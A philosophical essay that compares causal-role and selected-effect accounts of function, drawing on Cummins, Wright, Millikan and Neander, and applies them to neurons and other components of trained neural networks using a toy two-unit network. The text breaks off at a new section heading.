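# Causal-Role and Selected-Effect Functions in Neural Network Components

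## What it means to say that part of a network is for something

The heart pumps blood and makes a noise with every beat, but biologists call only the pumping its function. To state a part's function is to single out one of the many things it does as what it is for. Philosophers of science have disagreed since at least the 1950s about what being "for" something means.

Researchers also assign functions to parts of trained neural networks. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a network does from its internal workings, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the field's aim as "to describe the function of different network components". A component is any part of a trained network that someone might assign a function to. Like a heart, a component has many effects at once, so a claim that it is for detecting French text, for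 example, needs an explanation of why that effect is its function and the others are not.

### What people ask of an account of function

"Function" cannot simply mean "effect". *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) recounts the philosopher Carl Hempel's example of the heartbeat, which produces heart sounds even though producing them is not its function. Hempel explained the difference by saying that circulation brings nutriment and removes waste, which an organism needs for its "proper working", while the sounds meet no such need. This explanation relies heavily on the idea of "proper working", but someone who does not yet know what an organism's parts are for may not know what counts as its working properly either.

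According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, last major revision February 2026), philosophers usually ask three things of a better account. One is that it should distinguish a function from accidental usefulness. Noses hold up glasses, but that is not what noses are for. Heart sounds raise the same difficulty, because they may help keep a patient alive when a doctor listens to them through a stethoscope.

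An account should also make clear what a function explains, and the main dispute is whether it explains why the part is there. Many philosophers have assumed that it does, and that vertebrates, for example, have hearts because hearts pump blood. Cummins thinks this assumption is appealing because it holds for tools. If someone asks why a sundial has an upright piece, "because it casts a shadow that shows the time" is a good answer, since somebody put the piece there for that reason. But suppose a fragment of stone lodged in a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and the local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries. Showing the time may well be the stone's function by now, but the stone is not there because it casts a shadow. Nobody put hearts in vertebrates either, so for Cummins what a heart does can explain how blood circulates but not why vertebrates have hearts. His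 opponents answer that hearts differ from the stone because the pumping of earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce, and so helped bring about the hearts that exist now.

Trained networks fall between the real sundial and the accidental one. They are artifacts, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. No engineer put a particular neuron in place to do a particular job, so we can't say what most components are for by citing a designer's reasons, as we can with the real sundial.

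Finally, an account of function should allow for malfunction, the failure of a part to do what it has the function of doing. A heart too weak to move enough blood is still for pumping, which is why doctors call it defective rather than just unusual. The account must therefore let a part have a function that it cannot perform.

Of the three demands, critics most often reject the one that an account of function allow for malfunction. Cummins holds that if something's function in a system is to pump, it must be able to pump in that system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on this view, a heart that cannot circulate enough blood to sustain life because of a hole in its dividing wall lacks the function. The philosophers Paul Davies and Arno Wouters also deny that malfunction matters much to how biologists assign functions, and Wouters wants to free the subject from the influence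 of the philosophy of mind. Ema Sullivan-Bissett replies that malfunction may be unnecessary for describing biological practice but is essential to philosophers who hope to explain mind and language in natural terms. The encyclopedia treats all three demands as canonical in the debate, though none is universally accepted and none is a strict test that an account must pass.

An account of function can meet some of these demands without meeting all of them. In *Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions*, Rubner defines the function of an item as a typical way in which items of its type contribute to what a containing system can do, and argues that this definition still distinguishes function from both accident and dysfunction. The argument depends largely on the word "typical", since one weak heart can fall short of what hearts typically do. The comparison class is less obvious for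 a neuron that occurs in a single network.

### How a part works and why it is there

Some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Most later writers start from a distinction that the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr drew in *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961). For Mayr, a functional biologist asks how an organ or molecule operates, and answers mainly by experiment, isolating one component, controlling everything else and repeating the test until the component's contribution is clear. An evolutionary biologist asks "Why?" and studies the history that produced the organism. Mayr warned that "why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?", and he took evolutionary biologists to be asking the historical "how come?".

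Someone can answer the how question about the heart by describing its chambers, valves and rhythm of contractions, but answering the why question requires talking about ancestors. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, in *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, summarise Mayr's distinction between proximate causes, which are immediate ones such as physiology, and ultimate causes, which are evolutionary ones such as natural selection. In Mayr's view, these address different questions, so their answers don't compete.

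The two main philosophical accounts of function match the two questions fairly well. A part's causal-role function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it, which answers the "how" question. Its selected-effect function is the past effect that explains, through a selection process, why the part is there now, which answers the "why" question. Some philosophers accept both accounts and hold that biology needs one notion to explain why traits are present and another to explain what they contribute. For the heart, both accounts usually give the same function, pumping. But feathers may have spread at first because they helped in mating displays and become useful for flight only much later, in which case what they contribute now differs from what first made them common.

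The ethologist Niko Tinbergen asked four questions about any animal behaviour, concerning its mechanism, its development in the individual, its evolution and its function. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adapts them to AI systems. Mechanism becomes the internal cause of a behaviour, and development becomes the engineering by which the machine acquires it, including the training data. Evolution becomes the incentives that shaped the dominant models, and function becomes the purpose the machine serves or the consequence it brings. All four questions concern a whole machine and its behaviour. For a single component, the historical question would fall mostly under development, because training shaped the component. The wording for function also fails to separate purpose from consequence, although the heart's noise is a consequence without being a purpose.

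*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance from causal role. An experiment can show that changing a component changes the network's behaviour without showing what the component does. Similarly, if cutting a wire silences a radio, the wire may have carried either power or the signal.

### The parts of a trained network

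A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. The weights are the numbers that the calculation multiplies by. Training sets them, and they stay fixed in ordinary use afterwards. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the calculation produces, and they change with every input. They carry a great deal of information about what the network is computing, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that a human reader sees only lists of raw numbers.

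In the simplest case, a neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, applies a fixed rule to the sum and passes on the result. A neuron between the input and the output is called a hidden unit. In language models, "neuron" usually refers to the hidden units of layers called multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, as it does in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how such a neuron affects the rest of the model. It multiplies one fixed list of numbers by its current activation and adds the product to a running total that later layers read.

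A neuron can be described by what makes it fire or by what it adds when it does, and the two descriptions can look quite different. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output towards the word "John" in two unrelated cases, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Sharkey and colleagues accept either description as an account of a component's functional role, though they prefer to have both.

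The example of the nose and the glasses also has a counterpart in neurons. Shone and Dunlap identified neurons in open models that generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search does. This is useful to the person checking the text, but it does not show that the neurons are for detecting harmful text.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keep a separate list of activations for each token. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that MLP layers process information within a single token position, while attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head's weights determine which positions it draws on and what it carries over from them.

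Researchers often find that a single neuron responds to several things with no obvious connection. The most famous case, according to Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. For years, such cases led many researchers to look for units other than neurons, though Cammarata thinks the field drew the wrong lesson from them. A direction is a weighted combination of many neurons' activations, treated as one quantity, such as 0.6 times one neuron's activation plus 0.8 times another's. A feature is a direction, or some other pattern of activation, that researchers take to correspond to one concept or property of the input. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that people use "feature" both for the pattern inside the model and for what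 the pattern stands for outside it, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Only the pattern is a component of the model, so only it can have a function in the sense at issue.

A circuit is a set of connected components that a researcher takes to carry out a task together. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use the word for the processes by which features interact. Lindsey and colleagues study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They trace a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour the answer "Austin".

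Training needs a training objective, which is a quantity to lower or raise. For a language model, this is typically the error in predicting the next word, and gradient descent is the procedure that lowers it. For every weight, gradient descent works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, then changes the weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this many times. Such an objective scores only the network's output. It does not specify what any neuron, head or feature should do, so we can't learn what a component is for by looking at the objective.

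### A network with two hidden units

A very small network makes it easier to keep these matters apart. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is either on (1) or off (0). Hidden unit h1 passes on x1 unchanged, and hidden unit h2 passes on x2 unchanged. The output is

v1·h1 + v2·h2,

where v1 and v2 are weights, the only ones that training changes. The target is 1 when only x1 is on and 0 when only x2 is on. After training, v1 is near 1 and v2 is near 0.

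| Input | h1 | h2 | Output | Output after training | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only x1 on | 1 | 0 | v1 | near 1 | 1 |
| Only x2 on | 0 | 1 | v2 | near 0 | 0 |

The mechanism of this network is fully known, so anyone can calculate what it will do for any input and what it would do with either unit missing. If two people still disagree about the functions of its parts, it is not because they don't know how the network works.

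In the trained network, h1 has several effects that could count as what it is for, just as the heart both pumps and thumps. It passes on x1, shows whether x1 is on, raises the output to about 1 when x1 is on, and keeps the error low in that case. Only some of these effects depend on v1. For example, h1 would pass on x1 just as accurately if v1 were 0.

It is unclear whether h2 is for anything. It carries x2 perfectly, so a researcher who recorded its activation could always tell whether x2 was on. But h2 barely affects the output, and removing it would change almost nothing, so it might be for nothing. The small weight v2 does suit the task, because the output should be 0 when only x2 is on and v2 keeps it near 0, but that may be a fact about the connection from h2 to the output rather than about h2.

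## Function as a part's contribution to a capacity

On the causal-role account, we can say whether h2 has a function only after we say what we want to explain about the network. Cummins gave the account its standard form in 1975. He reached it by rejecting two assumptions that he found in almost everything philosophers had written about function since Hempel's 1959 essay and Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961).

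### The assumptions Cummins rejects

One assumption, which lies behind the sundial example, is that a part's function explains why the part is there. Another problem with this assumption is that something else could often have done the same job. Surgeons have put artificial pumps into circulatory systems, so if an animal's blood circulates, we can deduce only that the animal contains something that circulates blood, not that it has a heart. Nagel treated the part as necessary for the function, so that plants perform photosynthesis only if they have chlorophyll. But Cummins points out that the function of his left kidney is to remove waste from his blood, and he could do without it as long as the right one worked. He also denies that appealing to natural selection lets us explain a part's presence by its function.

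The other assumption is that a part performs its function by contributing to some activity or condition of the system that contains it. The problem is that every effect contributes to some condition or other. A beating heart keeps the circulatory system from being completely quiet, and the appendix keeps people vulnerable to appendicitis. A theorist who starts from contributions therefore has to say which activities and conditions count. If only functions of the whole organism count, the theorist must explain what gives a whole organism a function, and a single-celled animal may not have one. Against the proposal that only activities and conditions that help the species survive count, Cummins imagines that flying no longer helps pigeons survive. Biologists would still say that a pigeon's wings have the function of enabling it to fly, and they would still want to know how the wings do it.

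Cummins calls theories of this kind "selected-effects" theories because the theorist selects some of a part's effects and counts only those as functions. Hempel's theory qualifies, although it makes no appeal to evolution. The philosopher Karen Neander later gave the phrase its now usual meaning, which refers to a part's history of selection. Cummins's objections to "selected-effects" theories are therefore mostly objections to theories other than the ones the phrase now describes.

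### The definition

According to Cummins, scientists sometimes explain a capacity by showing that it follows from a general law. Archimedes' principle, for example, explains why an object that weighs less than the water it displaces rises when released under water. At other times, scientists break the capacity down into simpler ones. They can explain how an assembly line makes a product by describing the task each worker or machine can do and the order in which the tasks happen. Cummins calls the way the tasks are organised a "program", a term he uses for any organisation that a flow chart could show.

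Functions belong to this second style of explanation. Suppose that a system s can do G, and that A is an analysis of how it does so. For Cummins, the function of a part x in s is to do F, relative to A, if and only if:

1. x is able to do F in s; and
2. A explains appropriately and adequately how s can do G, and does so partly by citing x's ability to do F.

In the usual example, x is the heart, F is pumping, s is the circulatory system and G is carrying food, oxygen and waste around the body.

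The words "relative to A" mean that a part has a function only under a particular analysis. "The heart functions as a pump" sounds complete only because everyone takes the usual analysis for granted. If an assembly line makes several products, a worker's abilities may matter for only one of them, so the worker's function depends on which product's assembly we are explaining.

The first condition concerns what the part can do in the system now, whatever its designer intended. It is fairly weak, since many things that could pump never function as pumps. The second condition limits functions to the abilities that the analysis uses. Cummins does not spell out what makes an analysis adequate, but presumably it must at least be true, so a researcher's mistaken account of how a system works does not give its parts functions.

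Neither condition depends on the part's history, so an exact copy of a heart, assembled by chance this morning and connected to the same vessels, would have the same function as the original. The system also does not have to benefit from doing G.

### The noise of the circulation

Critics raise the liberality objection, that a definition like this gives functions to too many things. Cummins tests his own definition with a deliberately trivial analysis. Each part of a mammal's circulatory system makes a sound, and together these sounds form a "circulatory noise", which the system can make at various volumes and speeds. The heartbeat makes the noise throb, and the speed of the throbbing can vary because the heart can beat at different rates.

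Presumably, the heart can make a throbbing sound, and the analysis uses that ability to explain something the whole system can do. Making that sound therefore seems to be one of the heart's functions.

Cummins does not mind every claim of this kind. If psychologists explained some mental tendency by the regular thump of the heart, he thinks it would sound perfectly natural to say that the heart functions as a noise-maker. He objects only to getting the function so cheaply. His answer is that an analysis is more worth having to the extent that:

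- the capacities of the parts are less sophisticated than the capacity of the whole;
- they differ from it in type; and
- the parts need a complex organisation to produce it.

The analysis of circulatory noise does badly on all of these. It explains a noise in terms of smaller noises, and the parts need hardly any organisation to make it. Cummins contrasts it with computing, where researchers can cite parts that only store ones and zeros to explain how a machine solves logic problems. The gap between those abilities is wide, so the explanation depends heavily on how the parts are organised.

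Cummins admits that the difference is "a case of more-or-less". As organisation matters less, talk of functions makes less sense, but there is no point at which it becomes simply wrong. He calls this "philosophically disappointing" and sees no way to avoid it.

Cummins's measures handle simple cases well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* describes an example from the philosopher Paul Griffiths, in which a bit of dirt stuck in a pipe happens to act as a one-way valve. The dirt's ability to obstruct the liquid is neither simpler than the pipe's ability to control the flow nor very different from it, so the analysis is of little interest. But the analysis can still be true. To deny that the dirt has any function, Cummins would have to say that the analysis is not "appropriate", but he treats appropriateness as a matter of degree.

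The measures help less when a complex system does something that nobody would call its purpose. A disease can have an intricate mechanism, and a good analysis of how it kills a patient would assign functions to the parts that contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some commentators consider this a virtue of the approach, while others find it too far from what biologists normally do. Assigning these functions seems harmless if the aim is to explain how the disease works, since a pathologist needs to know what each part contributes. It is a problem only if "function" must also mean what the part is for.

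A further difficulty is that the measures apply only after someone has chosen a capacity to explain. On the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Cummins leaves this choice to researchers' interests, so the heart is a pump relative to circulation and a noise-maker relative to sound, and neither is its function in an absolute sense. In a footnote to the 1975 paper, however, Cummins says he cannot take seriously the possibility that all such distinctions are arbitrary. But his measures rank analyses by how much they explain, so a good explanation of the wrong capacity would still rank highly.

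### Restricting the kind of system

Later philosophers tried to make the account stricter by limiting the systems it applies to. In *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, Craver (2001) argues that Cummins's measures are only symptoms of a good analysis. Cummins never explains what makes one capacity "less sophisticated" than another or "different in type" from it, so Craver replaces the loose idea of a system with that of a mechanism. A mechanism consists of things and their activities, organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting state to a final one. To state a part's role, a researcher has to show how the part fits into this organisation, including what it interacts with, where it is and when it acts.

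Craver illustrates organisation by contrasting a glass of gin with the circulatory system. The volume of the gin is the sum of the volumes of its parts. Stirring the gin makes no difference, any portion can replace another of the same size, and the portions do not work together to produce the total. In the circulatory system, a kidney cannot replace a heart, and rearranging the vessels would usually stop the blood from flowing properly. Craver takes this contrast from the philosopher William Wimsatt. Researchers can also use it to design experiments, learning what a part does by removing it, moving it or substituting another part.

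Craver also notices that Cummins leaves it unclear whether a part's function is what it does by itself or its contribution within the larger system. We can say that the heart contracts, expels blood, pumps blood through the circulatory system or distributes oxygen. It can contract by itself, but it needs blood to expel, and it distributes oxygen only if the lungs and vessels work too. Craver thinks a full description should give both the part's own activity and its contribution. Someone may know, for example, that spark plugs make sparks without knowing what the sparks do in an engine.

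This makes a claim about function more precise, but it rules out few functions. Craver says that the sound of the heart is irrelevant to circulation but may be relevant to a diagnostic mechanism, which would include the doctor who listens to it. He also accepts that harmful processes such as arterial hardening have mechanisms. In his view, the process at the top of the analysis is just something somebody wants to understand, build, control or predict.

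According to *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, by 2013 Craver held that functions depend on the researcher's perspective and that the world contains only causal relations. The paper argues that he cannot then treat the levels of a mechanism as independent of perspective, because researchers use a function to decide which parts and activities belong to the mechanism. For example, Galen and William Harvey saw different parts of the heart as important because they had different ideas of what it did. Galen thought the heart moved clean blood past blood that carried waste, so he took its central wall to be a filter. Harvey compared the heart to a pump and so identified the roles of its muscles. If the argument is right, a researcher can't use the organisation of a mechanism as a neutral test of which capacity to explain.

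Paul Davies proposes a different restriction, that a part has a function only in a hierarchical system, where lower-level parts contribute to a higher-level capacity. Brandon's 2001 review of Davies's *Norms of Nature* gives some of the cases that Davies hopes to exclude. The water cycle is a mere cycle, like the seasons, and not part of a hierarchical system, as the menstrual cycle is, so clouds do not have the function of producing rain to make plants grow. The solar system has the wrong sort of hierarchy, so disturbing Neptune's orbit is not a function of Uranus. The heartbeat makes the breastbone vibrate, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davies would not count this as a function, because it contributes nothing to any larger capacity of the circulatory system or the organism.

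It is harder to see how this rules out circulatory noise, since the sounds of the parts do contribute to the sound of the whole. In any case, Brandon notes that Davies still has to accept more functions than common sense does, because so much of the world is hierarchical.

Davies wants to do without selected-effect functions. He treats a population of animals as a system with a capacity to evolve, so that a trait's selected effect becomes its contribution to that capacity. Parsons, in another review of *Norms of Nature*, replies that this is no reason to abandon selected-effect functions. Even if they are a special kind of causal-role function, biologists may have good reasons to keep both notions.

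### How anatomists use causal roles

Amundson and Lauder (1994), a philosopher and a biologist, offer a different defence of Cummins in *Function Without Purpose*. They argue that functional anatomists, who study how the structures of animals work, already use a notion of function much like his. Suppose an anatomist wants to explain how a fish's jaw crushes things, and finds that one muscle pulls two bones together. If a single strong muscle simply forces the bones shut, the analysis has little value by Cummins's measures. It is more valuable if the muscle is weak, the jaw rolls and grinds in three dimensions, and the muscle's job is to move one bone into a supporting position at the right moment. In that case the muscle does something much simpler than the jaw does, and the anatomist has discovered a complex organisation.

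The anatomist may have chosen this jaw because the fish eats snails, but the analysis does not depend on that fact. If someone found that the fish also used its jaws to make mating sounds, the anatomist might test the muscle under new conditions, but the function already assigned to it would not change.

Amundson and Lauder think that the usual counterexamples are irrelevant to this kind of work. These include the "function" of clouds in making rain, from Ruth Millikan, another defender of selected effects; the movements of geological plates, from Neander; and the heart's contribution to an animal's weight, from Elliott Sober. Scientists don't do functional analyses of such things, because the organisation is too simple for an analysis to be useful. Amundson and Lauder also accuse the critics of a double standard. Millikan and Neander don't let odd imaginary cases count against their own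 accounts, because they say they are explaining a scientific notion rather than ordinary usage, yet they use ordinary intuitions about clouds and geological plates against Cummins.

That reply is fair for anatomy, but it leaves the definition as liberal as before and depends on anatomists rarely attempting trivial analyses. Amundson and Lauder support it with Millikan's observation that, in the actual world, the things with an interesting organisation are the things with a history of selection. The reply is weaker for a large trained network, which is complex throughout, so an analysis of almost anything it does, including things nobody wanted, could do well by Cummins's measures.

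Amundson and Lauder prefer causal roles partly because selected effects are very hard to establish. Joel Kingsolver and Mimi Koehl tested models of insects with very short wings and found that the wings gave no aerodynamic benefit but did help the insects to warm up. Perhaps wings first spread because they controlled temperature and only later because they enabled flight. Even when biologists know the effect that selection favours, they may not know which trait to credit. If insects that fly for longer leave more offspring, for example, wing area, muscle chemistry and body length may all change together over generations. These difficulties are a good reason for anatomists to study a muscle without waiting for its evolutionary history, but they do not show that the muscle lacks a selected effect.

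In *Functional Analysis and the Species Design* (2017), Neander argues that physiologists do not use Cummins's notion of function at all, and that they explain how bodies and brains work with two other notions. On the minimal notion, a part's function is roughly what it does. What she calls a part's normal-proper function is what it is supposed to do and can fail to do. A physiology textbook describes how a normal human body operates, and a doctor then describes how a patient's body differs from this. Neander thinks that normal-proper functions help to explain how a body works even if past selection fixes them. If so, an account of why a part is there can supply the functions that researchers use to explain how the system works.

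Some of the anatomists' usage fits the minimal notion better than it fits Cummins's. Amundson and Lauder quote the influential view of Walter Bock and Gerd von Wahlert that a structure's functions include all the physical and chemical properties that arise from its form. An anatomist might study how a muscle behaves at 40 percent of its resting length, even if it never contracts by more than 10 percent in the animal's life. Bock and von Wahlert count what the muscle can do at that length as a function the animal does not use, whereas Cummins counts it as a function only if it helps to explain something the animal can do.

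### The two hidden units again

In the small network from earlier, h1 copies x1 and h2 copies x2, and training left v1 near 1 and v2 near 0. Suppose we want to explain how the network gives an output near 1 when only x1 is on and near 0 when only x2 is on. When only x1 is on, h1 carries the 1 from x1, and the connection with weight v1 passes it on almost unchanged. Our analysis has to cite what h1 does, so h1 has the function of carrying x1 to the output.

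In the second case, we have to explain why the output stays near 0. The small weight v2 keeps it there by blocking what h2 carries, and the network could do without h2. The connection from h2 may therefore have a function, but h2 has none relative to this capacity, because its ability to carry x2 does not help explain how the network succeeds.

Now suppose we want to explain instead how the network allows an outside reader who can record the hidden units to find out whether x2 is on. The reader can do this because h2 copies x2. We cite this ability in the analysis, so h2 has the function of carrying x2 relative to the new capacity. (The reader could also work out x2 from h1 if exactly one input is always on, but if the inputs vary independently, h2 is the only hidden unit that carries x2.) Bock and von Wahlert would probably say that h2 had this function all along but the network did not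 use it.

Cummins's measures give both analyses a low score, so we can't use them to dismiss only the reader's analysis as trivial and conclude that h1 has a real function and h2 does not. The reader's analysis explains how the network makes x2 available by citing a unit that makes x2 available. The analysis of the output explains little more, since it cites one unit that copies a number and a weight that leaves the number almost unchanged. Neither hidden unit affects the other, and their contributions are added together.

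Craver's restriction does not settle the matter either, because the reader and the network together could form a mechanism, as a doctor and a heart do when the doctor listens through a stethoscope. Likewise, the neurons that Shone and Dunlap found could detect harmful text have that function relative to a person's ability to screen documents by recording those neurons, whether or not the language model itself uses them that way.

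If a researcher says that a neuron is for detecting French, and means a causal-role function, the claim is incomplete until the researcher names the capacity the neuron contributes to. The neuron might help the model predict the next word of a French sentence, or it might help a person sort documents by language. It could do both, so two researchers who name different capacities may not disagree. Neither claim would explain why the model has that neuron.

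The researcher could insist that only the network's output matters. Then h1 would have a function and h2 would not, which is probably what most people would want to say. But the researcher would need a reason from outside Cummins's definition. They could point out that training adjusted the network according to its output, or that people usually build networks for their outputs. The first reason appeals to the network's history and the second to somebody's purpose, and Cummins designed his definition to do without either.

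## Function as the effect a part was selected for

The main rival to Cummins's account holds that a part's function is the effect it was selected for, so it relies on the history that Cummins leaves out. On this view, zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, gives the standard explanation that earlier stripes deterred flies and so helped striped zebras leave more offspring than stripeless ones. Because the effects of earlier stripes explain the stripes zebras have now, no effect has to produce its own cause.

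Turning this idea into a definition took philosophers several attempts, and stones caused much of the trouble.

### Wright's formula and Boorse's counterexamples

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed the first influential definition in 1973. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, quotes the version from Wright's 1976 book, on which the function of X is Z if and only if:

1. X is there because it does Z; and
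2. Z results from X's being there.

The first condition, that a part is there because it has a certain effect, separates functions from lucky benefits. Noses hold up glasses, but that is not why noses are there. Wright added the second condition, that the effect results from the part's being there, to rule out cases such as oxygen in the blood. Oxygen is there because it binds to haemoglobin, but binding is how it comes to be there, not a result of its being there, so binding is not its function.

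Wright also had an answer to Cummins's point that an artificial pump could circulate the blood. The point is damaging if, as Hempel assumed, an explanation of why hearts exist must let us deduce that they exist. Godfrey-Smith credits Wright with a looser idea of explanation, on which an explanation need only rule out some alternatives or make them less likely. Pumping can then help explain why animals have hearts, even though something else could have circulated the blood.

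In *Wright on functions* (1976), the philosopher Christopher Boorse replied with examples that fit Wright's formula but have no function. In one, a scientist about to mend a broken laboratory hose breathes in chlorine leaking from it and passes out. The break is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the break is there, but releasing gas is not the break's function.

Godfrey-Smith adapts Boorse's cases into a simpler one. A small rock holds up a larger rock in a fast stream, and the current would wash the small rock away if it stopped holding up the larger one. Holding up the larger rock explains why the small rock is there, so that is its function under Wright's formula.

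The trouble comes from the word "because", which covers any way a thing's effects might keep it in place. Wright denied that "because X does Z" could be reduced to a claim about what things like X did in the past. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, also objects that Wright never explains how what X does now could cause X to be there now.

### Millikan's proper functions

Millikan's own definition is explicitly about the past. She calls the functions it picks out "proper functions", using "proper" in the old sense of "one's own" and not as a term of praise. In rough form, an item A has F as a proper function only if one of these conditions holds, and either is close to being enough:

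1. A began as a reproduction of earlier items, for example as a copy. Those items actually performed F, partly because they had the properties that A reproduces, and A exists because they performed it.
2. An earlier device produced A. In its circumstances, that device had F as a proper function of its own, and it normally gets F done in such circumstances by producing something like A.

Philosophers call the first kind of function direct. A heart has the direct function of pumping because pumping by earlier hearts helped spread the genes that build hearts. The small rock has no direct function because it is not a copy of earlier rocks that held up other rocks, and the break in the hose is not a copy of earlier breaks. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping, even if it can no longer pump, because its function depends on its history.

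A derived function is one that an item gets from the device that produced it. Suppose someone invents a can opener that works on a new principle, and it fails to open cans. It is not a copy of any earlier can opener and has never opened anything, but Millikan still counts it as a can opener. She thinks that people's intentions also have proper functions, which match what the people intend. The inventor's intention had the function of getting cans open, and it produced the can opener as a means of doing so.

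Copying alone is still too weak a condition for having a function. In her later essay *Biofunctions*, Millikan notes that her simple description of a lineage fits every stage of a cyclical process, such as clouds producing rain that fills the lakes from which new clouds form. She therefore also requires that the lineage survived because of a correlation between its distinguishing traits and their effects. A correlation needs contrasting cases, so, roughly, the traits must have won out over actual competitors. Clouds don't meet this requirement because they did not become common by outcompeting a rival that made less rain.

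### Neander's definition and the role of natural selection

Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, identifies the selection process as natural selection. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, quotes her definition in full. A proper function of an item X in an organism O is to do whatever items of X's type did that:

1. contributed to the inclusive fitness of O's ancestors; and
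2. caused natural selection to select the genotype that X expresses.

Inclusive fitness covers an organism's own reproduction and the help it gives to relatives that share its genes. An organism's genotype is its genetic make-up.

This leaves much less to interpretation than Millikan's general notion of reproduction, but it covers only organisms, whereas Millikan wanted one definition for hearts, words, customs and tools.

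Neander's fitness condition also excludes an effect that simpler definitions would count as a function. Some fruit flies carry a gene called segregation distorter. In males with one copy, the gene disables the sperm that carry the rival version, so 95 to 99 percent of the working sperm carry the distorter. Males with two copies are sterile or die before they can breed. Disabling rival sperm explains why the gene survives, so it would be the gene's function if a function were any effect that selection had favoured, but biologists don't describe the gene that way. Godfrey-Smith proposed that, for its effect to count as a function, a part must also have contributed to the fitness of the larger system containing it. Buller points out that Neander's definition already requires this.

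William Harvey identified the heart's function two centuries before Darwin, which is an obvious objection to defining function in terms of selection. Millikan replies that she is offering a theoretical definition, like the definition of water as H2O, rather than describing what people have in mind when they use the word "function". People could recognise water long before chemists knew what it was. Neander defends much the same account of function, but she believes that analysing concepts has an important place in the philosophy of science and thinks Millikan is wrong to give up on it.

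A selected-effect account must also distinguish between effects that always occur together. A polar bear's coat is both warm and heavy, and the bears with the warmest coats also have the heaviest. Buller separates the two effects using a distinction from the philosopher Elliott Sober. There was selection *of* heavy coats, because heavy-coated bears survived, but selection *for* warm ones, because the warmth helped them survive. In the same way, natural selection favoured hearts because they pumped, and the thumping came with it.

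To draw this distinction, a biologist has to know which effects contributed to survival and reproduction, and how. Buller argues that this requires applying an analysis like Cummins's to the ancestors. Griffiths, in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, defines a trait's proper functions as the ones it would have in a Cummins-style explanation of its ancestors' fitness. The two accounts are therefore closer than they look, because a selected effect is a causal role that earlier parts had, relative to the capacity to survive and reproduce. History, rather than a researcher's interests, determines that this is the relevant capacity.

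Buller thinks that a trait can have a function without a history of selection. Selection requires variation, and some useful traits may never have varied. Suppose every animal of some species has always used the same physiological process to make its sperm or eggs. The process had no rival, so there was no selection for it, but it helped each generation to produce the next. Under what Buller calls the strong theory, which requires selection, the process has no function. His weak theory requires only that the trait is hereditary and that it helped earlier bearers to reproduce by having the effect in question. Useful traits with no history of selection may be common, since field studies have found selection for many traits of bodily form but for very few physiological traits and almost no biochemical ones, probably because these vary less.

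### Organs that have lost their use

None of these definitions specifies how far back the relevant history goes. The human appendix once housed bacteria that could break down cellulose. *Sex and Death* (Sterelny and Griffiths, 1999) describes it as a relic of past selection that no longer improves anyone's fitness in that way. If any past selection counts, every human appendix has the function of digesting cellulose and fails to perform it.

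Godfrey-Smith avoids this by counting only recent history. On his version, usually called the modern-history view, a trait's functions are the effects that recently led natural selection to maintain it. What first established the trait is a separate question. Many biologists also speak this way, distinguishing a trait's evolutionary explanation from its functional one. Breaking down cellulose has not recently helped to maintain the appendix, so the appendix has lost that function and is not malfunctioning.

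"Recent" is vague, and Griffiths proposed a way to measure it. According to *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2023), he counts as recent the last period long enough for the trait to have started to regress if it had not been contributing to fitness. Ostrich wings show how functions can change. Ostriches' ancestors used their wings to fly, but living ostriches use them for balance and display. If balance and display have recently helped to keep the wings, they are now the wings' functions, and flying is not.

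*Proper Function and Recent Selection* raises the difficulty for the modern-history view that a trait with an obvious function may not have undergone any recent selection for it. The trait may have stopped varying, or selection may have maintained it for some other effect. For example, if no animal in a species has been born with a much weaker heart for a long time, selection has had nothing to remove, but it would be odd to conclude that the hearts are no longer for pumping. The paper instead proposes a "Continuing Usefulness" account, which focuses on whether a trait has remained useful rather than whether it has recently been under selection.

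The choice of cut-off matters for any part whose effects have changed over time, such as a component that helped a network early in training but does nothing by the end.

### Neurons that outlast others

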